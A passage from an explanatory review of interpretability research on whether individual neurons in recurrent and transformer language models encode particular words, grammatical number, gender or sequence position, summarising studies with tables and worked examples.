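The network had 50 neurons for nine labels, enough for five separate neurons per label, but many neurons were still shared between labels. Sharing should be much more likely in a network with 20,000 output words and far fewer neurons than words. The four networks that Xin and colleagues trained from different random starting points used different neurons for the same label. But they tended to use similar neurons for the first and later words of the same type of name, which suggests that they learned something about the type as well as the individual labels.

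### One neuron for singular and one for plural

Much stronger cases of localisation come from grammar. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM language model trained to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. The model has no separate encoder and decoder. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and checked whether it gave a higher probability to "greet" or "greets". They then set each of its 1,300 neurons to zero, one at a time.

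Only two neurons had a large and consistent effect on the difficult sentences. Neuron 776 affected those with plural subjects, and neuron 988 affected those with singular subjects. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Example | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
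| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |

Without the right neuron, the network often scored little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The neurons kept the subject's number (singular or plural) in their memory cells while the network read the words before the verb. Their output weights for singular verb forms differed clearly from those for plural forms, so the same neuron could help choose between "greet" and "greets" or between "sing" and "sings". It carried only the verb's number, and other neurons had to determine which verb it was.

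Another neuron, 1150, helped control the storage. It was active from the subject to the main verb, and its connections pushed the gates of both number neurons towards keeping the old value and blocking new ones. The triggering neurons in Lee and colleagues' GRU control gates in a similar way.

Even in this network, other neurons also carried information about number. Removing either of the two made little difference in simple sentences. When Lakretz and colleagues excluded both, a linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the remaining neurons for several words, until another noun appeared and those neurons switched to its number. Removing the ten short-range neurons they identified reduced accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. The network therefore had a distributed code for simple cases and a localised one for difficult cases.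 Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) later traced number agreement along paths through an LSTM's gates and neurons, instead of treating each neuron separately.

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) found similar results for French gender in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*. They trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia and tested whether the networks matched adjectives to nouns in gender, for example by choosing "bleue" rather than "bleu" for a dress ("robe", which is feminine). They removed each of the 1,300 neurons in turn. Their abstract reports one to five critical neurons per network, but their list has at most three for any network. Removing one critical neuron could reduce accuracy by more than 40 per cent in some sentences with another noun between the first noun and the adjective.

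The damage was mostly to feminine nouns. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the network treats masculine as the default and needs an active signal only for feminine nouns. If so, the network's weights would already favour the masculine form, and a neuron that appears to represent gender may instead represent a departure from that default.

A neuron can also carry information about a property without being essential for detecting it. Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM, whose value indicated whether a product review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed this neuron and found that a classifier could detect sentiment almost as well from the remaining ones. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron.

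### Which information fits into one neuron?

The properties that come closest to having their own neuron are simple ones shared by many words. In these tests, number and tense have two values each, so one neuron can represent either property with a high and a low activation. Position has more values, but they are ordered, so a single neuron can represent it approximately with an activation that rises or falls through the sentence. Word identity has thousands of possible values in no natural order, so a single neuron could represent it only with a separate, very precise activation for each word.

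The task also seems to matter. Bau and colleagues took a neuron that tracked tense in an English–Arabic network and looked for its closest match in each of the other networks. In most of the translation networks, the match was also among the best neurons for predicting tense. In two of the three networks that only reproduced English, the match didn't predict tense at all. A network that copies "supported" can process it as one item, while a network that translates it into Spanish has to produce a verb with the right ending. Tense may get its own neuron when the network has to use it separately from the rest of the word.

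This could also explain why gender looks localised in the French language models but was hard to change in the Spanish translations. In the French test, the adjective was given and the network only had to choose between its masculine and feminine forms. A neuron can control that choice without carrying any information about which word it is. In the Spanish examples, changing the gender required a different noun.

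Common function words are the most likely exceptions. A network that outputs "the" in almost every sentence might benefit from a neuron for it, but even in the study by Bau and colleagues, the clearest detector of "the" was a combination of neurons. They examined only the encoder, where "the" was an input word, and left the decoder for future work. Testing whether a neuron stands for "the" as an output word would require finding a decoder neuron that raises the logit of "the" but not those of similar words, then checking that removing the neuron affects "the" much more than "a" or "this".

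## How does one state keep several words in order?

A decoder without attention usually has to store more than one word. To reproduce "the silver moon rises", it needs all four words in its starting state, and the same neurons may help to store several of them. The state also has to link each word to its position, because "the moon rises silver" contains the same four words.

### What a sentence vector retains

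Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, measured how much information about a sentence one vector retains. They trained LSTM autoencoders, which read a sentence and then reproduce it, on a million Wikipedia sentences, and gave the encoder's final vector to probes with one hidden layer. One probe predicted which of eight ranges the sentence's length fell in. With large enough vectors, it was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always choosing the most common range. Another predicted which of two words from the sentence came first. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

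Some of that 91 per cent could come from English word order, since "the" usually precedes its noun. But when Adi and colleagues gave the probe the two words without the sentence vector, accuracy fell sharply, so the vector does record order. When they shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding it, the probes did nearly as well as before, but the decoder's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2. The vector therefore held information about order that the decoder did not use.

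With an accuracy of 91 per cent on pairs, about 17 of the 190 pairs in a twenty-word sentence would be in the wrong order. A third probe, which predicted whether a given word was in the sentence, became less accurate as sentences grew longer. It did best with vectors of 750 numbers and worse with 1,000, although the decoder's BLEU score kept rising. Adi and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder had learned enough English to rely less on the vector.

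They ran the same tests on a simpler sentence vector, the average of the sentence's word vectors. The average ignores word order, but a probe could still recover the sentence's length from it in 45 to 65 per cent of cases. This is possible because vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel out, so the average gets smaller as the sentence gets longer. The size of a vector can therefore carry information separately from its direction.

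In *Neural Machine Translation with Word Predictions*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2017) tested whether the decoder's initial state identifies the words of the coming translation, regardless of their order. In a Chinese–English GRU with attention, 45 per cent of a predictor's ten best guesses appeared in the human translations. Training the network to make these predictions raised the figure to 73 per cent and improved BLEU from 34.96 to 37.49. But the predictor also received an attention-weighted summary of the source sentence, so these figures don't measure the state's information alone. Weng and colleagues also don't compare the predictor with one that always guesses the ten most common English words, many of which would appear in at least one of the four human translations of each sentence.

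### Nine random tokens in one state

Neither study shows how a vector links a word to its place. Csordás and colleagues investigated this with a task that has no grammar to help the network. A GRU reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and has to write the tokens back in the same order. There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens, and the training set had one million sequences, so the network can't memorise them. The GRU has no attention, but as it writes, it receives each token it has just written.

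Five networks were trained at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 neurons. The networks with 48 neurons reproduced 95 per cent of new sequences without error, those with 64 reproduced 97 per cent, and all the larger ones reproduced about 100 per cent.

The obvious way to store the sequence is to give each position its own part of the state. Csordás and colleagues looked for linear subspaces, which can lie at any angle to the neurons, rather than assuming that each part would be a set of neurons. They tested the subspaces by copying them from one run to another. Suppose the target output is "b d a c". In the base run, the network reads "x d y c", which differs from the target at positions 1 and 3. In the source run, it reads "b e a f", which matches the target only at those two positions. If each position has its own subspace, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source run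 into the base run should make the network write "b d a c".

As in the transfer of counts between runs, a learned rotation expresses the state in new coordinates, some of which are then copied. Here the procedure learns which coordinates belong to which position. It may give one position more coordinates than another or leave some unassigned. The GRU's own weights stay fixed throughout. A trial succeeds only if the network outputs the entire sequence correctly.

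The first row of the table gives the results of this test. The others give the results for the two further ideas that Csordás and colleagues tried.

| What the edit replaces | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of adjacent tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
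| A token's vector, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks of the two largest sizes store each position in its own subspace. The smaller networks also solve the task, so they must store the sequence some other way.

### Storing adjacent pairs

A network might store the sequence "b d a c" as the pairs "b d", "d a" and "a c" instead of as single tokens. After it outputs "d", it receives "d" as its next input, finds the pair that starts with "d", and outputs "a". Repeated tokens would make this ambiguous, because "d a d c" has two pairs that start with "d". The networks reproduce such sequences, so pairs could be only part of their method.

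Changing one token in the middle of the sequence means replacing both pairs that contain it, and the source run must have the same neighbouring tokens. This edit worked in 54 per cent of trials with 128 neurons and 97 per cent with 256, where the edit for single positions mostly failed. Its success at 1,024 neurons adds no evidence that the network stores pairs because, as Csordás and colleagues explain, any network with a subspace for each position will also pass this test.

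With 48 or 64 neurons, both edits failed almost completely. This might have been because the search was too weak to find subspaces in such a small state. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that received a blank token at each writing step instead of their own output. In these networks, the edit for pairs succeeded in 95 per cent of trials with 64 neurons, so the search can work in a state of that size.

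### Storing order as magnitude

The update gates suggest another explanation. In the 64-neuron network, they all rise gradually towards 1 during reading, so each token leaves a smaller trace than the one before it. The size of a token's trace could then encode its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network has to remove the outer layer to reach the next.

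A state with two neurons is enough to show how it works. Let token a have the vector (1, 0) and token b the vector (0, 1), and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b a" is then:

```
1 × (1, 0)  +  0.1 × (0, 1)  +  0.01 × (1, 0)  =  (1.01, 0.1)
```

To read it back, the decoder writes the token with the largest trace, subtracts that trace, and repeats:

```
(1.01, 0.1)    first number is larger:   write a, subtract 1 × (1, 0)
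(0.01, 0.1)    second number is larger:  write b, subtract 0.1 × (0, 1)
(0.01, 0)      first number is larger:   write a
```

The first neuron carries both the first and the third token, so neither neuron corresponds to a single position. The decoder can do the subtraction because it receives the token it has just output.

A GRU can produce nearly the same state with its update gate, z. If the proposed values are the token vectors and z is 0, 0.9 and 0.99 at the three steps, the state after "a b a" is about (0.90, 0.10). The gate has to rise during reading because, with z fixed at 0.5, the newest token would contribute most to the state and the decoder would write the sequence backwards.

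Csordás and colleagues also built a model that stores tokens this way, with each scale 0.4 times the previous one. They trained only its token vectors and output layer, and it reproduced every test sequence. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that the traces of all later tokens add up to less than the current token's trace. At 0.4, they add up to at most 0.67 of it.

To find out whether the trained GRUs use such a code, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position j, and used them to swap one token for another:

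```
s_j   = g γ^j + β j + b
h_new = h + s_j * (e_new - e_old)
```

The main term, g γ^j, shrinks by a constant factor at each position when γ is below 1. In the two-neuron example, changing the second token from b to a means adding 0.1 × (1, −1) to (1.01, 0.1), which gives (1.11, 0), the state for "a a a". In the trained GRUs, the same kind of edit gave the right sequence in 83 per cent of trials with 48 neurons and 87 per cent with 64. With γ and β both fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the edit succeeded in only 21 per cent.

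However, the same edit also works 94 per cent of the time in the networks with 1,024 neurons, which have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because each neuron can have its own scale. The symbols g, γ, β and b each stand for one number per neuron, so the scale can drop to almost nothing after position 2 in some neurons and after position 5 in others, which is close to storing the positions separately. The edit's success in the small networks is therefore evidence for magnitude coding only when combined with the failure of the other two edits.

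Because each neuron has its own scale, the edit also doesn't strictly test whether a token keeps its direction. If a token's vector is (1, 1) and the scales at some position are 0.5 and 0.1, its trace is (0.5, 0.1), which points in a different direction.

### Why the decoder can read what a probe cannot

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from a network's state after it finished reading. The table shows how often each probe got every token right in networks with 64 neurons.

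| Probe | Networks that receive their own output | Networks that receive blank tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Nonlinear, all tokens at once | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without the token just written | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with the token just written | 98% | 100% |
| Repeated subtraction of scaled vectors | 97% | 96% |

The two-neuron example shows why the linear probe fails. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the two numbers in the state always add up to 1.11, so the first one alone identifies the sequence:

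| First number | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | a a a | a a b | a b a | a b b | b a a | b a b | b b a | b b b |

A linear probe that chooses between a and b applies one threshold to this number. A threshold of 0.5 identifies the first token perfectly. The second token runs a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b along the row, so no single threshold gets more than six of the eight right. The third token alternates, so reading it would take seven thresholds.

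A nonlinear probe can set several thresholds, so it could in principle read such a state. But the number of thresholds it needs doubles with each position, reaching 511 for the ninth token even with only two symbols. The probe also has to learn all these fine distinctions at once. The decoder avoids this problem by repeating one simple operation, and it only has to identify the largest trace at each step.

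The GRU probe still recovered a quarter of the sequences when it wasn't given the token it had just written, and a larger probe might recover more. The result is therefore a little weaker than Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that a decoder can't read these states unless it receives its own output.

They attribute the small networks' use of magnitude coding to a shortage of room. Separate storage needs a distinct direction for each combination of token and position, which makes 270 directions for 30 tokens and nine positions (they say 300), whereas magnitude coding needs only 30. But the networks that received blank tokens also had 64 neurons, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of their sequences, so 64 neurons can hold nine tokens in a linear form. A shortage of room may favour magnitude coding, but the networks used it only when they received their own output and could use that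 output to subtract each trace.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption in interpretability research, holds that networks represent every feature as a direction in the state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the GRU result as a counterexample to this form. Whether it is one depends partly on how linear representation is defined. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which is whether a linear probe can recover a feature. The state (1.01, 0.1) is a sum of three vectors, one for each combination of token and position, so the representation is linear. But the features are not linearly accessible, because the vectors for "a" in positions 1 and 3 differ only in length.

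### Do positions have their own neurons?

The copying test alone can't show whether the subspaces correspond to sets of neurons, because a subspace can combine all the neurons. But in the networks with 1,024 neurons, individual gates switch sharply, which indicates that they largely do. If so, zeroing the neurons that freeze at position 3 should mainly damage the third token, but Csordás and colleagues don't report this ablation.

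Searching the 64-neuron networks for the neurons responsible for the third token would not give a useful answer. Every neuron's gate closes at about the same rate, so any neuron may contain traces of all nine tokens, and zeroing it could disturb every position. A ranking method would still rank some neurons highest, but the ranking would not show that the code is in the relative sizes of the traces.

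The GRU that places requested words probably doesn't rely on repeated subtraction, since it worked almost as well when the tokens fed back to it were random. Given random tokens, an onion-type decoder would subtract the wrong vectors and soon lose the sequence. Repeated subtraction is also better suited to a network that writes words in the order it read them, or in reverse. If one word were requested for position 5 and then another for position 2, the network would have to set each word's scale by its requested position rather than by reading order.

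### Does magnitude coding occur outside small GRUs?

Csordás and colleagues found only magnitude coding in the smallest networks, but larger ones had linear alternatives. They doubt that magnitude coding could serve as a general memory that can be read in any order. They expected other gated networks, such as LSTMs, to use similar codes but didn't test any. They also note that large language models have to fit a vast number of features into a comparatively small state, which could favour compressed codes there too.

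Numerical precision sets another limit. If each scale is 0.4 times the previous one, the ninth token's scale is about 0.0007. In the 16-bit format that Csordás and colleagues tried, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a neuron with a value near 1 couldn't register the ninth token. The GRUs still learned the task easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many neurons store overlapping versions of the sequence and compensate for each other's errors.

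*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) has since tested magnitude coding directly in an LSTM with 128 neurons that repeats English words sound by sound. The first sound changed the encoder's state most, and later sounds changed it less, as magnitude coding predicts. But the same sound also changed the state in different directions at different positions, and the directions were less similar the further apart the positions were.

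Momeni and colleagues therefore propose a spiral, in which a sound's trace both shrinks and turns as its position advances. They compared ways of editing the state to replace one sound, such as turning "ant" into "ast". An edit with a rotation produced the intended word more often than the scaling formula of Csordás and colleagues, although it had fewer adjustable numbers (896 compared with 1,024). It also did better than copying subspaces. A spiral can combine features of magnitude coding and separate storage, because a right-angle turn between two positions would give the same sound an independent direction at each.

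Edits also failed more often when the new word would break the sound patterns of English. The network's code for position evidently depends on the sequences it was trained on, an effect that experiments with random tokens can't detect. A GRU or LSTM trained on real sentences may therefore store common word orders more reliably than unusual ones.

Another drawback of repeated subtraction is that it uses up the stored sequence. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) examines recurrent models that write a stored sequence several times in a row. The state followed much the same path during every copy, and the average path from the other copies explained about 87 per cent of the variation in each one. Paths for different sequences had almost nothing in common. The content therefore remains in the state after being written, whereas a decoder that only subtracted would have nothing left for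 the second copy.

### How attention relieves the state

With attention, the decoder no longer has to keep the whole sequence in one vector. Bahdanau and colleagues note that their network becomes a plain encoder-decoder if the summary it computes for each output word is always the encoder's last state.

Aitken and colleagues worked out what the states contain once attention is available. They split each state into three parts:

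```
state = average state at this step
        + average shift for this word
        + remainder
```

The first part of the state depends only on the time and the second only on the current word, so any information about earlier words must be in the remainder. The simplest task was to replace each symbol in a sequence of 15 to 20 symbols with its counterpart, as in turning "B A C" into "2 1 3".

In recurrent networks with attention, the remainder was negligible in the encoder, so each encoder state held little more than its step and its word. The decoder's states held mainly the step. At step 4, the decoder's state resembled the encoder's state from step 4 more than any other, so attention selected that encoder state. The word part of the selected state then raised the logit of the right output, so the decoder did not need to store the words. The decoder's own neurons also had negligible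 output weights, so ablating them to look for neurons that favour "2" would find almost none at the output layer.

In networks without attention, the split into three parts explained little because the remainder was large. The study therefore doesn't show whether these networks kept the words in separate subspaces, in pairs or at different magnitudes.

The division is much less clean in real translation. Aitken and colleagues measured how much the encoder's states for the same word vary between occurrences. In the recurrent network with attention, removing the time part eliminated 90 per cent of this variation in an artificial task of following commands, but only 8 per cent in English–French translation. Most of the variation in translation therefore came from something other than time, such as the surrounding words.

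In the command task, "run twice" means "run run". The encoder's state after "twice" depended on the verb before it, and the state after "run twice" was close to the state after "run run". A recurrent encoder can therefore combine neighbouring words in a single state, even with attention.

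## Which transformer neurons raise or lower the probability of a particular word?

A transformer doesn't carry a hidden state from one step to the next. It gives every token its own vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed. The output layer computes the logits from the final sum. (The models below, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, have no separate encoder and decoder. They predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it.)

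A transformer's neurons are the units in its feed-forward layers. A recurrent neuron's value is a direct input to the output layer, whereas a transformer neuron adds a vector to a running sum. The transformer neuron's direct effect on a word depends on how well that vector matches the word's output weights.

### A neuron's contribution to a logit

Each neuron in GPT-2 has a reading vector k, which determines when it is active, and a writing vector v, which it adds to the sum:

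```
activation_i       = f(x · k_i)
added to the sum   = activation_i * v_i
effect on logit(w) = activation_i * (v_i · e_w)
```

Here x is the running sum, and e_w is the list of output weights for word w. The dot means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

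This way of interpreting a neuron comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). The neuron's activation depends on the text, but the match between v and e_w is fixed once training ends, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary for a neuron without running the model.

The formula covers recurrent neurons as the special case where the writing vector has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all others. The match is then a single output weight, and the effect is the neuron's value times that weight. Transformer neurons can't each have their own coordinate, because there are far more neurons than coordinates. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons but only 768 coordinates in its running sum.

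The formula gives only the direct effect. Later layers also take the sum as input, so what the neuron added may change their outputs, and the model rescales the final sum before it computes the logits.

To see what the writing vectors promote, Geva and colleagues sampled 120 neurons from GPT-2 and had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 tokens that best matched each neuron's vector. The students linked 37 per cent of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. One neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. Geva and colleagues conclude that neurons promote general concepts rather than specific tokens. The students found no pattern for most of the GPT-2 tokens, but they may have missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without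 context.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the matches predict what the model writes. They picked 10 neurons that matched harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A neuron for "an"

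Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large is probably the clearest example of a neuron for one word. Researchers found it while studying how the model chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word it hasn't written yet. Their prompt was a sentence about picking a pear, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

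They then reran the lemon prompt, overwriting some of its activations with values from the apple prompt. Doing this one layer at a time pointed to the feed-forward part of layer 31, so they repeated it there one neuron at a time. Overwriting neuron 892 alone restored 50 per cent of the lead that "an" had lost to "a". Overwriting the whole feed-forward part restored 49 per cent, so the layer's other neurons made almost no net difference.

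The neuron's weights fit this result. Its writing vector matches "an" far better than it matches words such as "any" or "had", and its next best matches are other forms of the same word, such as "An". In about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

The evidence therefore includes weights, correlation and overwriting, and none of the recurrent studies offers all three for a single neuron and a single word. However, the overwriting used only one pair of prompts, and half of the lead came from elsewhere. Several other neurons also match "an" fairly well and may supply part of that half.

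Clean cases like this may be rare. For example, a neuron in layer 28 that seemed specific to "though" also promoted "however". The researchers therefore searched for pairs of a neuron and a token that matched each other much better than either matched any other token or neuron. They checked the five best pairs, and in all five the neuron's activation closely tracked the prediction of its token. GPT-2 Large has about 184,000 neurons, and nobody has reported how far down the ranking the clean pairs continue.

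### Neurons that promote or suppress a set of words

A neuron for "an" could be an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Like Bau and colleagues in their translation study, they found each neuron's closest match in the other networks, using 100 million tokens of text. They then subtracted the match score that random mixtures of neurons would get. In a medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average, compared with 4.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2.

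These "universal" neurons had a much clearer effect on words than most. In the later layers, almost all of them belonged to one of three types:

| Type | Effect on the logits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a related set of tokens and leaves most others alone | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers a related set of tokens | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
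| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises tokens that begin with a space |

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five medium-sized models and, with small differences, in five models from another family, Pythia. They suggest that the model first raises plausible candidates and then corrects its confidence in them. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five models through training and found that over 80 per cent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages, and that removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

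A search based on correlation can be misleading for suppression neurons. A neuron that suppresses years is far more active when the next token is a year, probably because it responds whenever a year is plausible but not certain. A probe would therefore select it as a neuron for years, because its activity helps predict them, even though it lowers the probability the model gives them. Finding out whether a neuron raises or lowers a word's probability requires looking at its writing vector or changing its activation.

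Automatic descriptions of neurons are often based on the texts that activate the neurons, so they are open to the same mistake. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests an alternative, in which a language model writes the description from the tokens that best match a unit's vector. One of the methods compared in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence by giving the describing model 20 strongly activating texts and the tokens closest to the neuron's reading vectors. Those vectors help explain what activates the neuron, but identifying the words it promotes would still require the writing vector.

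### Neurons that change confidence in every word

Some neurons have a large effect on the output although their writing vectors don't match any word well. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how these "entropy neurons" work. Before GPT-2 computes the logits, it subtracts the mean of the final sum's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the output weights map to almost zero. This hardly changes the logits directly, but it increases the standard deviation, so the division makes all the logits smaller.

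In the earlier example with "cat" and "dog", the logits 2.6 and 1.8 gave "cat" a probability of 69 per cent. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits fall to 1.3 and 0.9, and the probability of "cat" falls to 60 per cent, though it is still the more likely word.

In the smallest GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in these. To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once letting the standard deviation change and once holding it at its original value. Holding it constant removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several model families, including a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

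Entropy neurons can have a large effect on a model's confidence. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about how it continues. Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron's activation during the repetition from rising above its average in the first copy. This lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by up to 70 per cent. Someone who ranked neurons only by their direct contribution to logits would have missed this neuron.

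They also describe "token frequency neurons", which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. One such neuron, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. These neurons can change which word the model chooses without carrying any information specific to that word.

### Neurons for rare words

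*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that a small group of neurons in the final feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models has an unusually large influence on rare tokens, even though these tokens appear too seldom in training for a model to learn much about them.

The study set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed on a sample of 25,088 tokens. Loss is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. The researchers ranked the neurons by the size of the change in loss, whether up or down. They defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, after removing the very rarest because these behaved erratically.

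For common tokens, neurons' influence fell smoothly with rank. For rare tokens, about 1 per cent of the layer's neurons had more influence than predicted by a curve fitted to the middle of the ranking. Liu and colleagues call these rare-token neurons. Their activations were also more closely related to one another than those of random neurons. In three Pythia models, describing 95 per cent of the variation in the group's activations took 72 to 79 per cent as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 88 or 89 per cent for random groups.

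The text gives no absolute changes in loss, so the practical importance of these neurons is hard to judge. A follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), reports relative differences in influence. For common tokens, a neuron's influence fell by a factor of about 3.6 with each doubling of its rank. For rare tokens, the influence of the top 15 to 20 neurons exceeded the fitted curve by more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which is at least 1.6 times the fitted value if the logarithms are natural.

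The group's papers use different cut-offs for what counts as rare. The cut-off is the 15th percentile in one, but the 50th in both the follow-up and the original preprint, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). That preprint put the special group at 1.7 per cent of the layer in a Pythia model. The papers' results on whether these neurons form clusters also differ. In the follow-up, a measure of clustering was about the same for rare-token neurons as for random ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, it was higher for rare-token neurons in all five models and roughly double in most of them, but the researchers conclude that there is no clustering because only one difference was statistically significant. That paper also attributes the same scores to different model sizes in its text and its table.

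A more basic problem is that a change in loss doesn't show which words a neuron makes more or less likely. Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons can also change the loss on rare tokens, so some of the rare-token neurons may belong to one of these types. Checking their writing vectors and repeating the ablation with the standard deviation held constant would help tell them apart. Until someone does this, the results are evidence that a few neurons matter for rare words as a group, but not that any of them represents a particular rare word.

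### Are neurons the right unit?

Many neurons are active for several unrelated reasons, so researchers often study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of features and describes each model state with only a few of them. A transcoder learns a similar list but uses it to imitate a feed-forward layer. Two papers from 2026 suggest that researchers may have given up on neurons too early.

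Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two forms' logits. They then kept the top neurons, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the difference remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the top neurons to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, similar to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed.

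The result depended on what counted as a neuron. When Arora and colleagues instead used the coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward part adds to the sum, they needed about 100 times as many units. They think this is because the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages information to line up with individual neurons, but applies no such function to the coordinates of the output vector. By this reasoning, GRU neurons should be reasonable units too, since the gates and the tanh function act on each of them separately.

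Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the learned features of 13 published transcoders with neurons. Many of the features matched single neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing vectors. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58 per cent of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

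Whether neurons or transcoder features are the better unit depends on the purpose. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for its output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder. Without the correction, the neurons did worse. Transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately and were far better at detecting specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase in 76 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when only their strongest activations counted, but harder to interpret when weaker activations were included.

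Shabalin and Piotrowski also say that only features that match neurons recur when a transcoder is retrained, but their counts are less clear-cut. In the largest transcoder they retrained, about 22,000 features recurred and only 10,500 of them matched a neuron, although those 10,500 accounted for about three-quarters of the recurring features' activity.

Neurons compare more favourably with features for output words than for language models in general, because the late layers affect the logits most directly and also contain the most features that match neurons. But a single neuron is still a poor guide to narrow distinctions, such as "though" versus "however".

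### How do recurrent networks differ?

The share of neurons that helps to output a word seems much smaller in transformers than in the GRU that placed requested words. About 20 per cent of the GRU's neurons helped to output each word, whereas the rare-token neurons were about 1 per cent of one transformer layer. For verb agreement, 200 neurons are less than 0.05 per cent of the roughly 459,000 in Llama 3.1.

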